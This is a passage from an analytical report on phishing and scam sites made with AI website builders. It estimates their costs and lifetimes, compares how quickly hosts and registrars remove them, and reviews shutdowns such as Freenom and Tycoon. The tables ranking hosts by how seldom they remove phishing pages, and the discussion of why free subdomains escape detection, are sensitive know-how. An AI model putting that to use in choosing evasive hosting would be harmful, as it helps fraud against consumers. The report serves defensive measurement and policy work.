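Gen, which makes Norton antivirus, has published the fullest breakdown by type. *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) reports that the company blocked about 140,000 malicious sites on AI website builders between January and August 2025, or about 580 a day. Nearly half were copies of login pages for services such as Microsoft, Gmail and Amazon. About a quarter imitated cryptocurrency exchanges and wallets or promoted cryptocurrency investments, and the rest were general scams.

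The largest group is therefore the one whose pages were already almost free to make with kits. Fraudsters may use a new tool mainly for what they already did. Detection probably also inflates the share of copies, because a scanner can recognise the name and logo on a copied page, while an invented investment firm resembles thousands of honest small businesses. All the example addresses that Rubín and colleagues publish imitate well-known names. Their figures measure how often fraudsters use builders for each purpose, not how much the builders save them.

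The saving from using a builder should be larger for brands that phishers rarely target. Netcraft reports that fraudsters increasingly use builders to copy the login pages of human resources software, benefits portals and other suppliers that a company's employees trust but the public doesn't know. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's *Phishing Activity Trends Report* (2026) counted 941 brands attacked between April and June 2026, half of them five times or fewer. Phishers can't spread the cost of a custom page for such a brand over many sites. At the rates assumed earlier, a page that takes five hours to code and serves five sites costs $10 a site, compared with $1 with a builder. The builder therefore shortens the break-even lifetime by 15% when delivery costs $50 a site and by 60% when it costs $5.

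Kits can't easily close that gap with ready-made templates. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 3,375 targeted brands in the year to April 2026, while YY Lai Yu, one of the better-stocked rented services, had a little over 400 templates. Paid services such as darcula close the gap by copying any site on demand.

Scammers also use AI builders to make pages in other languages. Rubín and colleagues show a standard fake technical-support warning that someone had rebuilt in German with an AI builder. According to Malwarebytes, the maker of the Avast page could have asked for a Dutch version, or one for another brand, and had it within minutes.

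Fake employer scams combine copied pages with invented ones. The Nike and Adidas schemes end with a fake Facebook login, and phishing kits for that are easy to find. The interview calendar and careers page are harder to buy, but an AI app builder makes them quickly. APWG also reports an observation by the company Crane Authentication that job scams are increasing, which Crane attributes to the job market or the wider economy. Cheaper pages might be part of the reason, but nobody has tested this.

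Evidence on fake shops is mostly anecdotal. In *AI makes it easier to code websites including ones that scam consumers*, McCarty Carino (2026) came across a site that was probably AI-made while searching for the Italian hair care brand Davines. Malwarebytes' *Criminals are using AI website builders to clone major brands* (2026) describes a copy of the company's own site that took payments through PayPal and told buyers as little as possible about who was collecting the money. The seller avoided the identity check that Lovable's built-in checkout requires, and buyers could still pay in a familiar way. This weakens the earlier suggestion that the need to take payments would hold back fake shops, at least until PayPal closes the account.

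Proofpoint saw Lovable links in text messages promoting investment scams but gives no number. AI app builders ought to help most with sites for invented banks and investment firms, but people who run these schemes in bulk already had something cheaper. *A $25 template helped scammers build hundreds of phantom bank domains* (Markovic, 2026) describes a network of non-existent banks that lent credibility to romance scams and other frauds. If a single purchase covered 200 of the domains, the template cost 12.5 cents a site. Like the $249 starter kit that Markovic described, the template leaves builders with an advantage mostly in one-off inventions, such as a single shop or a careers page for one target.

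### Addresses, sites and campaigns

Proofpoint reported that it had detected tens of thousands of Lovable URLs as threats in every month since February 2025. APWG counts sites instead, because phishers can advertise one site through thousands of customised URLs. At 1,000 URLs per site, 30,000 URLs would be 30 sites, and at ten per site they would be 3,000. Lovable took down one group of "hundreds of domains" in the week that Proofpoint reported its findings, so the number of sites was not tiny, but the published figures don't allow a closer estimate.

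Companies also count some of the same sites and draw on one another's articles, so the number of articles has grown faster than the number of independent observations. One Lovable gate page appears in both Proofpoint's and Trend Micro's published lists of malicious addresses. KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites Proofpoint's totals and Guardio's benchmark as evidence, and Malwarebytes refers back to the abuse of v0.

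Each company sees only what its own customers receive. Proofpoint's figures come from the email of organisations that buy its filtering, so they leave out most of what reaches people on personal accounts or through social media. Gen's come mostly from home users. Gen says it protected nearly 190,000 users from the 140,000 sites, or about 1.4 per site. Either most of these sites attracted very few visitors, or Gen's customers were a small share of those who saw them.

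None of this measures what share of phishing involves a builder, but Netcraft's figures for two unnamed platforms allow a rough estimate. The reports it tracked on one rose from under 250 in January 2025 to over 4,000 in October. The other went from about ten attacks a month to more than 1,500 in March 2026. APWG counted 1,069,681 phishing sites in the second quarter of 2026, or about 357,000 a month. At their later levels, Netcraft's two platforms would make up about 1.1% and 0.4% of that, and Gen's 17,500 sites a month about 5%. The shares are rough because the months differ, reports can repeat the same site, and Gen's total includes many sites on older builders.

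Growth in phishing on the builders is also weak evidence that phishing as a whole has grown. APWG's total rose 10.1% between the first and second quarters of 2026, and June's 425,808 sites were the most in any month since April 2023. But the April 2023 figure was 40% higher, at 597,789, and neither Lovable nor v0 had launched by then. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2026* found that phishing on free or cheap hosting accounts fell between the 2024 and 2025 studies, largely because phishers used Google's Blogspot less, and rose again in 2026 as they used other providers more. Interisle lists AI tools such as v0 among the attractions of the newer hosts. Some phishing on AI app builders may therefore have moved there from Blogspot. Free and cheap subdomains accounted for 432,990 of the 4,251,720 attacks that the Cybercrime Information Center counted in the year to April 2026, or about 10%.

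### Tracing a page to its builder

Counts of abuse on Vercel are weak evidence about abuse of v0, because phishers can also use Vercel to host sites they write themselves, as developers have long done. DeHarty illustrates the growth of the problem with a chart of Vercel use in phishing that begins in 2022, but v0 launched in 2023. The article doesn't explain how Cofense distinguishes pages made with v0 from pages that somebody uploaded.

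Kaspersky's products blocked more than 390,000 phishing pages on cloud platforms and decentralised networks between August 2025 and July 2026, according to Securelist. Cloudflare Pages had 24.9% of the links, Vercel's free subdomain had 13.8%, GitHub Pages had 13.7% and Netlify had 10.0%. GitHub Pages only serves files that the user already has, so phishers can make heavy use of a host that doesn't build the site for them. Lovable is not in the top ten, where the lowest share is 1.0%, so it either accounted for fewer than about 3,900 pages or was not among the platforms that Kaspersky examined. The checks that Lovable introduced in July 2025 could also have reduced its share.

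Rubín and colleagues call 140,000 sites AI-generated, but some may have been built without AI. Their example addresses are on Webflow, Squarespace, Odoo and similar services, which hosted websites for years before they added AI.

Counts based on free subdomains miss pages hosted elsewhere. KELA found the copies of a government login page on newly registered look-alike domains, which would not appear in a search for Lovable's free subdomain. KELA identified the tool only because the attackers had left Lovable's logo as the browser tab icon. Netcraft traced some cryptocurrency pages to AI because they still contained text from the model, in some cases including its warning about phishing. Netcraft's Luke Wood says that without a telltale subdomain, a generated site can look like any other.

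The strength of the evidence varies by case. COINBAIT's code contained Lovable's own components, which is about the strongest evidence available to outsiders. For the Avast page, Malwarebytes had only the tone of the notes and some leftover styling, and says it can't prove from the files that AI was involved, let alone which product made them. The most direct evidence of AI use comes from a case without an app builder. Rapid7's *Operation ASTERIX* (2026) describes an exposed server used in a cryptocurrency fraud, where researchers found the operator's requests to AI coding assistants alongside phishing panels, phone lists and fake wallet apps. An operator with that much infrastructure has little need for a hosted builder and would not be affected by a crackdown on Lovable or v0.

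Unit 42's comparison of AI services has a different bias. Misuse of website generators is easier to detect because they publish their output at an address that a security company can find, whereas a chatbot that writes a phishing email leaves no comparable trace. Website generators made up about 40% of the AI services that Unit 42 saw phishers misuse, although they accounted for only 4.3% of ordinary AI use. Writing assistants made up about 30% and chatbots almost 11%.

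### AI-written emails had made little difference

In the same August 2025 article, Proofpoint said that emails and scripts written by language models had so far had little impact on the threats it saw, but that website builders were lowering the barrier to entry. Proofpoint sells protection and so has an incentive to exaggerate threats, but its willingness to play down other uses of AI makes its warning about Lovable more credible.

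The contrast also makes economic sense. A phishing email is a few sentences long, and fraudsters can copy one from a real company or from each other, so a language model saved them little work. Copying a login page takes similarly little work, so Proofpoint's distinction is convincing for new sites and free hosting, but much less so for another copy of Microsoft's login page.

Unit 42 called the real attacks it had seen using AI website builders "relatively rudimentary" and doubted that they would deceive most people. Its two examples from May 2025 were a free-coupon page and a gift-card page, both leading to password-stealing sites elsewhere. In the February 2026 report that described COINBAIT, Google Threat Intelligence Group still judged that financially motivated criminals had made no breakthrough in developing AI tools.

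These judgements may be out of date, since models have improved a great deal and the kit sellers have added AI for writing lures as well as pages. As long as one subscription supplies both, it will be hard to tell whether the lure or the page brought in the victim.

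## How long phishing sites stay online

Security companies have counted phishing sites on AI app builders but have rarely measured how long each one stayed online. In the cost model, a site's lifetime matters as much as its price. A site that earns the assumed $2.50 an hour has to stay up for two hours to cover the cost of a $5 page. Published medians for phishing and scam sites run from about half an hour to about four months, and much of that spread comes from how researchers measure lifetime.

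### Where the clock starts and stops

Usually only the phisher knows when a site went live, so researchers measure its lifetime from an event they can observe, such as the domain's registration, the first victim's visit or the first report.

A domain's registration date is a poor starting point for measuring how long a phishing site stays online, because a phisher may hold the domain for weeks before using it. It is useless for free subdomains. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) found that phishing addresses on free website builders had a median domain age of 13.7 years, because the domains belonged to Weebly, Google or other established hosts. The median for ordinary phishing addresses was 71 days.

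Researchers can record when a phishing site goes live by running a decoy server that attackers use to host it. Ousat and colleagues cite a study that used this method to observe 643 phishing kits used by more than 470 attackers, and found that the kits stayed active for less than ten days. Most researchers instead measure a site's lifetime from the first report, which is easy to observe but leaves out whatever the site earned before anyone noticed it.

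Studies also measure to different end points. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) gives an average of 11.5 days between the detection of a phishing domain and its deregistration, and 23 days for squatted domains, whose names imitate a known one. A page can go offline long before its domain is deregistered, so these figures probably overstate how long victims were at risk.

Some phishing sites come back online after going down. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) treated a site as offline after three failed visits in a row, or 90 minutes. Of their 286,237 phishing addresses, 42% failed at least one visit and 3.2% worked again after three failures.

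Estimates for text-message scams show how much these choices can change the result. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025) gives a median lifetime of 118 days for 5,854 domains, and cites an earlier study that found a median of 0.53 hours. Scammers re-register and reuse old domains, so one long lifetime can cover several separate attacks.

Averages need care too, because a few sites last for weeks. Moore and Clayton (2007), in *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing*, found a mean of 62 hours and a median of 20. The lifetimes fitted a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values form a bell curve. With their estimates of μ = 3.01 for the centre of that curve and σ = 1.47 for its spread,

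median = e^μ ≈ 20 hours

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) ≈ 60 hours

They think this shape arises because removal depends on several independent conditions, such as whether somebody detects the site and whether the hosting company has dealt with phishing before.

For a fraudster with many sites, the mean lifetime is the right value of L in the profit formula if visitors arrive at a steady rate. They usually don't, so using the mean overstates income. Some old sites stay active, though. Threatpost reported that researchers including Tyler Moore found spam still advertising about 60% of the phishing sites that had survived a month.

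### Three large measurements

In early 2007, Moore and Clayton took reports from PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, and tested each site twice an hour. Of 1,695 ordinary sites, 57% were gone within 24 hours of the report, and one lasted more than 17 weeks. The researchers left out sites that were already down when testing began, so the true lifetimes were shorter.

They also estimated the number of victims from visitor statistics that 20 phishing sites had left exposed. A site removed within a day had about 18 victims, and each further day added about eight. Over an average lifetime of 61 hours, that makes about 30 victims, or one every two hours. The cost model's assumptions give the same rate, but the match is partly luck because the sample was tiny and is nearly 20 years old.

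In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tracked victims' visits to phishing pages directly. Many phishing pages load images from the real company's servers, so that company can see who visits the fake page. The researchers used a year of these records, ending in September 2019, from a large financial company that Lee and colleagues identify as PayPal. The records covered 404,628 phishing addresses, but only about 39% of the phishing hostnames known to target the company.

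The average campaign lasted 21 hours from first victim to last. The first victim arrived 8 hours and 44 minutes before any anti-phishing service detected the site, and the last arrived 12 hours and 26 minutes after detection. Almost 63% of the victims came before detection. The phisher's test visits seem to have begun about an hour before the first victim arrived.

Losses fell quickly once browsers began to show warnings. In browsers with built-in protection, phishing was 72% as effective one hour after detection as it had been before, and 44% as effective after two hours. From the seventh hour, it stayed below about 10% of its original effectiveness. A phishing site can therefore be almost worthless to its owner while it is still online.

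At least 7.4% of the visitors the company could identify as customers later suffered a fraudulent transaction, so the cost model's 5% looks low for a payment brand. The largest tenth of attacks drew 89% of the victims, so income was very uneven. The biggest campaign ran for 259 days on a hacked domain. Free subdomains hosted less than 1% of the phishing addresses but three of the 12 largest campaigns. One of those three lasted 56 days and drew more than 100,000 visits from known customers.

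Lee and colleagues (a different Lee from the one who collected 4,153 kits) ran the largest recent study. Over five months, their crawler visited every phishing address in the Anti-Phishing Working Group's feed every half hour until it went offline. After being listed, sites stayed online for a mean of 54 hours and a median of 5.5 hours. The median was 1.8 hours for sites imitating the US Postal Service and 8.7 hours for those imitating Facebook.

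| Study | Sample | Start | End | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Clayton | 1,695 sites, 2007 | PhishTank report | Offline | 62 hours | 20 hours |
| Oest and colleagues | 404,628 addresses, 2018 to 2019 | First victim | Last victim | 21 hours | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues | 286,237 addresses, published 2025 | Industry feed listing | Offline for 90 minutes | 54 hours | 5.5 hours |

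Oest's team found that the time before listing averaged almost nine hours and included most of the victims, although Lee and colleagues cite that work to support their view that this time is probably negligible. Adding the nine hours to Lee's median of 5.5 gives about 14 hours from the first victim to the site going offline. The sum combines a mean and a median from different periods, but it is a better guess at L than 5.5 hours.

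The 54-hour mean is also doubtful because, in the same study, sites that Google's blocklist caught lasted 56 hours on average and the rest lasted 36 hours, which would make the overall mean about 40 hours.

Lee and colleagues also found that sites with more than 100 visual changes had a median lifetime of 17 days, compared with 1.9 hours for sites with one. They conclude that changing a page's appearance prolongs its life, but the evidence doesn't support that. A crawler that visits every half hour needs about 50 hours to see 100 changes, so only long-lived sites could qualify. AI app builders make these changes cheap, but nobody has shown that the changes keep a site online longer.

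### Blocklist delay

Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist that Chrome, Safari and Firefox use to warn users, listed only 18% of the addresses in Lee's data. The median delay before listing was 5.8 hours and the mean was 4.5 days, and 84% of the listed sites had already gone offline by then. Seven smaller blocklists listed even fewer. Google's blocklist therefore cannot have reduced phishers' earnings from most of these sites.

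Google's blocklist did much better in Saha Roy and colleagues' study of ordinary phishing sites shared on Twitter and Facebook, listing 74% of them with a median delay of 51 minutes. The two teams used different sources and queried the blocklist in different ways, so the true coverage could be anywhere between their figures.

For sites on free website builders, Saha Roy's team found a median delay of six hours. The paper's coverage figures are inconsistent. It reports 18% overall and 31% after one day, but its results for individual hosts work out to about 45%. All are far below the 74% for ordinary sites.

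### Free hosts, then and now

Phishing sites used to have shorter lives on free hosting. Moore and Clayton tracked five free hosts in 2007, and phishing sites on each had a mean lifetime below the 62 hours for ordinary phishing sites. On Yahoo the mean was 24 hours, and about half of the phishing sites were gone before PhishTank listed them. They suggest that a free host can delete a suspicious site at once, while a paid host worries about a customer's business. One Italian host removed no phishing sites in the first month that phishers used it, then began removing them much faster.

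Moore and Clayton (2008), in *The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down*, found that how long a phishing site stayed online depended most on whether the owner of the imitated brand knew about it. They followed 395 free-hosted sites that imitated two well-known brands. The 240 that the brands' owner knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, and the 155 it had missed lasted 115 hours. The gap was similar for sites on hacked computers, at 3.5 hours against 104.

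Websites for invented businesses have no brand owner to complain about them. Sites for fake escrow agents, which take a buyer's money and vanish, stayed online for 222 hours on average, even though volunteers worked to remove them. Sites that recruited money mules lasted 308 hours. App builders probably save fraudsters the most on these sites, which also stay online the longest.

Free hosting had become an advantage to phishers by the time Saha Roy's team measured it again. From November 2022 to May 2023, the researchers collected 31,405 phishing sites on 17 free website builders, reported each one to its host and checked every ten minutes whether it was still up. They did the same for an equal number of self-hosted sites. Hosts removed 29% of the free-hosted sites, in a median of 9 hours 43 minutes, and 78% of the self-hosted ones, in a median of 3 hours 47 minutes.

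These medians cover only the sites that hosts removed. The median lifetime of all free-hosted sites was more than a week, because most of them outlasted the observation period. The paper gives that period as one week in one place and two in another. In the first week, the surviving sites alone added 119 hours (71% of 168) to the average time online per free-hosted site, against 38 hours per self-hosted site. Free hosting therefore gave phishers roughly three times as long online, but not three times the income, because visits decline over time.

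| Host | Phishing sites | Share removed | Median time to removal, removed sites only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weebly | 7,031 | 59% | 1 h 39 min |
| 000webhost | 5,934 | 59% | 45 min |
| Wix | 2,338 | 65% | 2 h 16 min |
| Blogspot | 3,156 | 9% | 6 h 51 min |
| Google Sites | 2,247 | 8% | 12 h 22 min |
| Firebase | 1,416 | 7% | 14 h 15 min |
| GitHub Pages | 942 | 9% | 20 h 34 min |
| WordPress | 786 | 5% | 20 h 50 min |

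Weebly, 000webhost and Wix together removed about 60% of their phishing sites, while the other 14 hosts removed about 10%. These three faster hosts usually answered the researchers' reports and also closed the phisher's account. WordPress and Firebase never replied.

Some of the gap may come from the sites themselves. About 14% of the pages had no form for stealing data, often because they only led to another site or a download, and many of these were on Google Sites, Blogspot and SharePoint. A moderator might see nothing wrong with such a page. Some of the sites may also have been legitimate, since the team identified them with an automatic classifier, but classifier errors could hardly explain a removal rate of 5%.

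### Why a free subdomain can last longer or go sooner

A free subdomain shares the reputation of its host, as Trend Micro notes of vercel.app and netlify.app. It also shares the host's age and security certificate, so it lacks two of the signals that give away a new phishing domain. Saha Roy and colleagues add that defenders find many new phishing sites by watching the public log of newly issued certificates, where a subdomain with a shared certificate doesn't appear.

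Either the registrar or the hosting company can disable a phishing site that has its own domain. A site on an app builder's free subdomain has no registrar of its own, so defenders rely on the platform to take it down. If the platform ignores a report, they can only block that one address, because blocking the whole domain would also block legitimate sites.

The same arrangement can work against phishers. A single company controls the page, the address, the database and the account, so it can remove every copy of a project at once.

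Lovable removed hundreds of domains in the week that Proofpoint reported them, which is the closest thing to a removal time for an AI app builder. The removals could have taken an hour or six days. There seem to be no published lifetimes for phishing sites on lovable.app, vercel.app, netlify.app or pages.dev (Cloudflare's free address). Saha Roy and colleagues saw phishing on Netlify but excluded Netlify because they classed it as a different kind of service. The data published by Lee and colleagues include 16,684 addresses ending in .dev and 7,104 ending in .app. Some of these were probably on these platforms, so somebody could use the data to work out their lifetimes.

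Until then, Firebase and GitHub Pages are the closest comparison, since developers use them for much the same purpose as Vercel and Netlify. Both removed fewer than one phishing site in ten. Those figures are more than three years old, though, and a host can improve quickly.

### Cloudflare's automated handling

Cloudflare (2025) reports that its median time to act on reports of phishing that it hosted fell from 3.4 days in the first half of 2024 to under an hour in the second half. Over the same period, the share of all phishing reports that it resolved automatically rose from 37% to 78%.

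Investigators used to look at every reported site. Now a scanner loads the page and records its code and network traffic. The system checks the results with classifiers and lists of known threats, then recommends what to do using rules based on investigators' past decisions. Investigators still handle the unclear cases. The rules also have to allow for malicious or mistaken reports, which could take an honest site offline.

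These figures come from Cloudflare itself and measure time from when a site is reported. They are still the best evidence that a large host can cut removal time by a factor of 80 or more. Faster removal did not drive phishers away, however, since Cloudflare Pages still led Securelist's count of phishing links on cloud platforms for the year to July 2026. An hour online after being reported may be long enough for phishers, or much of the phishing may never be reported.

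Netcraft's figures are harder to use because the company sells takedown services and has a reason to choose a flattering comparison. *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* gives Netcraft's own median takedown time as 33 minutes and credits its direct connections to hosts. *The 72-Hour Problem*, also from Netcraft, gives a time of 48 to 72 hours for takedowns through copyright notices.

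Reporting phishing domains to some registrars may not get them taken down sooner. For *INFERMAL* (2025), researchers reported 768 phishing domains to 22 registrars. The domains stayed up for 70 minutes on average, compared with 61 minutes for domains they hadn't reported. Registrars may already have been receiving the same information from commercial feeds.

### How fast removal would have to be

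When a host removes a site, the phisher can put up another. If R is the cost of each replacement, staying online costs R/L dollars an hour. A tool that lowers R from R₁ to R₂ leaves that hourly cost unchanged only if the lifetime falls in the same proportion:

L₂ = L₁ × R₂ / R₁

Suppose labour costs $10 an hour. Putting a phishing kit back online with half an hour of work and a $2 domain would cost $7, while republishing a copy of an AI builder project on a free subdomain in six minutes would cost $1. If each kit site lasted 14 hours, staying online would cost the kit user 50 cents an hour. The builder user would pay the same hourly rate if each site lasted only two hours.

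If a takedown also forces the phisher to pay for delivery again, S is part of R, and removal needs to speed up less.

| New delivery cost after a takedown | Replacement with a kit | Replacement with a builder | Lifetime that cancels the saving (now 14 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the gate page is still up | $7 | $1 | 2 hours |
| $5 | $12 | $6 | 7 hours |
| $50 | $57 | $51 | 12.5 hours |

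The required lifetimes don't depend on how much a site earns. But at $2.50 an hour, a site that stays up for 14 hours brings in $35, so paying $50 for delivery each time would lose money. The last row applies to phishers who earn more, for instance from bank accounts.

A host that waits for reports cannot remove a site within two hours, or even seven, because Oest's team found that detection came almost nine hours after the first victim. To meet the time in the last row, the host would have to remove the site within about four hours of detection, which Cloudflare's current speed would achieve. A host could meet a 24-hour commitment such as Lovable's and still act about 12 hours after the average campaign's last victim.

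Hosts can raise R instead of lowering L. If a host removes the gate page along with the site behind it, the campaign moves from the top row of the table to a lower one. This makes the gate page worth removing even though nothing is stolen on the gate page itself.

Closing the account and deleting every copy of the project has a similar effect. If the phisher has to build the page from scratch, a replacement costs $5 in labour instead of $1, and the site lifetime at which the saving disappears rises from 2 hours to 10. A host that acted within an hour of detection would just meet the 10-hour lifetime. The calculation assumes that the phisher kept no copy of the code elsewhere, but an experienced phisher would probably keep one.

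All of this assumes that builder sites stay online as long as kit sites on their own domains. If builder sites now last three times as long, as free-hosted sites did in 2022 and 2023, a host would first have to remove that advantage. DeHarty notes that signing up for Vercel is easy, so losing an account there is a small setback.

Hosts have more time to offset the savings from AI builders when a site is for an invented business, but they often don't know the site exists. If a new fake escrow site costs $50 to code by hand and $5 with a builder, removing it after 22 hours instead of the 222 that Moore and Clayton measured would keep the fraudster's cost per hour online about the same. A host can easily remove a site within a day once it knows about it. But volunteers who hunted for fake escrow agents had found only about a quarter of the sites that Moore and Clayton found by searching for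 phrases such sites reuse.

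## What price rises, identity checks and shutdowns did to attackers

Suppliers can make phishing harder or more expensive before a site goes live by charging more, asking for identification or refusing the customer. The best evidence on how attackers respond comes from domain registrars and phishing kit sellers, which predate AI app builders.

How much a phisher loses depends on the next-best supplier. If a phisher uses supplier A and could switch to supplier B, then

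Rise in the phisher's cost = min(new cost of A, cost of B) − old cost of A

Cost here includes labour and inconvenience as well as price. If a phisher switches from app builder A to app builder B, which costs a dollar more than A used to, the phisher loses a dollar whether A triples its price or closes. A can therefore lose all its criminal customers while phishing continues almost unchanged. Costs rise across the market only if close substitutes also become more expensive.

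### What registrars popular with phishers have in common

*INFERMAL*, a study funded by ICANN, the body that coordinates the world's domain names, examined why phishers favour some registrars. The researchers started with 534,000 blocklisted addresses from August 2023 to January 2024. They narrowed these to about 28,000 domains that phishers had apparently registered themselves, and had data on prices and services for 14,474 of them. They then counted the malicious domains for each combination of registrar and domain ending, and NameSilo's .top domains had the most, with 1,807.

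Their count model is a negative binomial regression, which suits counts where a few combinations have very large totals. It fits

Expected number of malicious domains = e^(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₁₄x₁₄)

to 1,066 combinations. Each x is a feature, such as the price or whether the registrar lets customers' software open accounts or buy domains automatically (an API). Each b shows how strongly the feature goes with abuse when the other 13 stay the same. For an API, b is 1.61, and e^1.61 is about 5, so registrars with an API had about five times as many malicious domains as similar registrars without one.

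The researchers also fitted an odds model, which compares the malicious domains with about 15,400 legitimate ones sampled according to registrars' market shares. The table converts the main coefficients from both models into percentages, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Registrar feature | Malicious domains (count model) | Odds that a domain is malicious (odds model) |
|---|---|---|
| API for accounts or purchases | +401% (+296% to +530%) | +13% (−8% to +38%) |
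| Free web hosting | +88% (+32% to +169%) | +22% (−18% to +82%) |
| Each $1 of discount | +49% (+38% to +61%) | +1% (+1% to +2%) |
| Each $1 off the ordinary price | +7% (+6% to +8%) | About 0% |
| Restrictions on who can register | −63% (−76% to −44%) | −19% (−27% to −10%) |
| Email or phone check before purchase | −70% (−76% to −63%) | +3% (−18% to +28%) |
| Refusing names that contain well-known brands | −7% (−37% to +38%) | −12% (−33% to +15%) |

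These registrars already differed from one another, and nobody experimentally changed their terms. ICANN's *Insights and Clarifications on the INFERMAL Study* (2025) warns that the 401% figure is a correlation and doesn't show the effect of an API by itself.

One reason, suggested by the gap between the two columns, is that the count model does not account for a registrar's size. Large registrars may be more likely to offer an API and also sell more domains to everyone, including phishers. In the comparison with honest domains, the API effect shrinks to 13% and could be zero. The effects of free hosting and of email or phone checks also become too small to tell from zero, leaving only discounts and restrictions with clear effects. However, the odds model would not detect the effect of an API that helped phishers and honest customers equally, even though withdrawing that API could still make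 phishing more expensive.

The price results also suggest that cost is not the only factor. The abstract gives the 49% as the effect of lower registration fees, but in the results that figure applies to discounts, and a dollar off the ordinary price goes with only about 7% more malicious domains. A phisher who cares only about cost should respond the same way to a dollar saved through a discount or a lower ordinary price. Registrars that run promotions may differ in other ways, for instance by pursuing volume and checking customers less. At face value, the 7% implies that a registrar would have to raise its price by about $10 to halve the abuse, while the average malicious domain cost only $4.71, against $8.62 for an honest one.

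The 88% estimate for free hosting is also weak because only 254 of the 14,474 malicious domains came with that offer. It is too uncertain to apply to Lovable or v0, though attackers may favour free hosting disproportionately, as Internet Society's *Exposing the Roots of Phishing DNS Abuse* says in its summary of the research.

### Asking who the customer is

The 63% drop for restrictions does not measure the effect of identity checks alone, because the researchers combined 14 kinds of restriction into one variable. Some registries ask for identification, while others require an address in the country or membership of a profession, or reserve the domain ending for one organisation. A phisher might avoid an ending meant for lawyers even if nobody checked any documents.

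*INFERMAL* cites research from 2011 on China's .cn registry, which started to demand formal documents and raised its minimum price from about 15 cents to $10. The number of spam domains under .cn fell substantially, and the spammers switched to other domain endings. Because the two changes happened together, their effects can't be separated.

The effect on .cn doesn't seem to have lasted. ICANN says .cn still requires identification but is now among the most abused domain endings, while Denmark's .dk, which also checks identity, has little reported abuse. ICANN attributes the difference to how well each registry carries out its checks and to wider conditions. It also warns that criminals can use stolen identities.

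Simpler checks are common. Of the 31 registrars that sold the malicious domains, 26 sent a confirmation email and six checked that a phone number worked. Attackers can get disposable email addresses and temporary phone numbers, so these checks probably deter only people in a hurry.

Porkbun warned customers who paid in cryptocurrency that it might verify their identity. It sold only 167 of the 14,474 malicious domains, while NameSilo sold 5,751, but Porkbun may have fewer customers.

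Sellers have a harder time refusing known criminals when they don't know who is buying. In May 2025 the United States sanctioned FUNNULL, a company that supplied infrastructure to investment scams. According to AEI, a think tank, FUNNULL kept buying domains after that and acquired about a million in 2025.

### Freenom stops giving domains away

Freenom ran five national domain endings, including .tk and .ml, and gave domains away. *INFERMAL* cites an earlier study that found 331 times as many phishing domains under free endings as under paid ones. *INFERMAL* also gives Freenom's share of all malicious registrations as 28%, but it dates the figure to 2013 and cites a 2023 study, so it is unclear which year the figure describes.

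Meta, which owns Facebook, sued Freenom for ignoring complaints about phishing. Freenom stopped taking new registrations in early 2023 and left the domain business the following year. Krebs on Security reported in May 2023 that phishing on Freenom's domains had dropped sharply. Phishers tend to use a domain soon after registering it, so the end of new registrations permanently reduced phishing on those domains.

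The effect on phishers' costs was small. Nearly half of the malicious domains in the *INFERMAL* data, which begin a few months after the halt, cost $2 or less. In the cost model, a phisher who uses a free kit spends $10 of labour on each site. Adding a $2 domain means the site must stay up 13% longer to break even when delivery costs $5, and 3% longer when delivery costs $50. Phishers who moved to a free subdomain paid nothing extra.

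Nobody seems to have followed individual phishers from Freenom to their next supplier, but the registrars' totals suggest that the business moved to a few other sellers instead of spreading out. According to *Study on Domain Name System (DNS) Abuse* (2022), five registrars accounted for 48% of all maliciously registered domains in 2021. In the *INFERMAL* data from after the halt, the top five had about half, though the comparison is loose because the earlier figure includes spam and malware. The 2022 study also estimated that about a quarter of phishing domains belonged to legitimate owners whose sites had been hacked. Registrars' prices don't affect phishers who use hacked sites.

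It is less clear whether phishing fell overall. The Anti-Phishing Working Group's count was high in April 2023, after Freenom had stopped offering free domains, so there was no immediate collapse. Every later month up to June 2026 was more than a quarter lower. The end of free domains could be part of the reason, as could changes in reporting, better filtering or the move to free subdomains.

Cheap domains are still easy to find. Interisle's *Malicious Registrations in the Domain Name Market* reports that 8.5 million of the nearly 85 million domains registered in 2025 under generic endings such as .com were on blocklists by mid-May 2026. Interisle thinks the true share of malicious registrations may be closer to 20% than 10%.

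### How big was Tycoon?

In March 2026, Microsoft, Europol and several companies seized more than 300 domains from Tycoon, the rented phishing service with session relay, partly under a US court order. Tycoon was the biggest phishing-as-a-service seller, so its case is the best test of how a shutdown affects customers.

The most quoted figure for Tycoon's market share, 89%, comes from a March 2025 Barracuda report. It is Tycoon's share of the phishing-as-a-service incidents that Barracuda detected in January 2025, so it leaves out phishing with simple kits or no kit.

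Barracuda's figure had already fallen to 76% by June 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Phishing-as-a-Service drives surge in cybercrime for 2025* (2025). Barracuda's *Tycoon 2FA didn’t die* (2026), published six weeks after the operation, cites the 89% of "a year ago" for comparison but gives no new share. A reader could easily credit the operation with a decline that began at least nine months before it.

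SecurityWeek's *Tycoon 2FA Loses Phishing Kit Crown Amid Surge in Attacks* reports that Tycoon had fallen well behind two rivals, Mamba 2FA and EvilProxy. As the third-place kit, Tycoon must have had less than a third of the attacks by the four leading kits, so a share under 30% is plausible.

Shadowserver's *Tycoon 2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Disruption* puts Tycoon's share of all phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked by mid-2025 at 62%, including more than 30 million emails in one month. The 62% must refer to a much narrower category, because 30 million is about 1% of the 2.4 to 2.9 billion email phishing threats that Microsoft detected each month in the first half of 2026.

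### Before and after the operation

Microsoft says Tycoon's phishing messages fell by 92%, from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. Volumes for the months in between can be calculated from Microsoft's monthly percentages.

| Month in 2026 | Tycoon messages | Change from the previous month |
|---|---|---|
| January | About 6.0 million | −54% |
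| February | About 8.7 million | +44% |
| March (operation) | About 7.4 million | −15% |
| April | About 5.8 million | −22% |
| May | 1.5 million | −74% |
| June | 1.2 million | −20% |

Nearly half of the fall had already happened by February. Measured from February, the drop is 86%, which is still very large.

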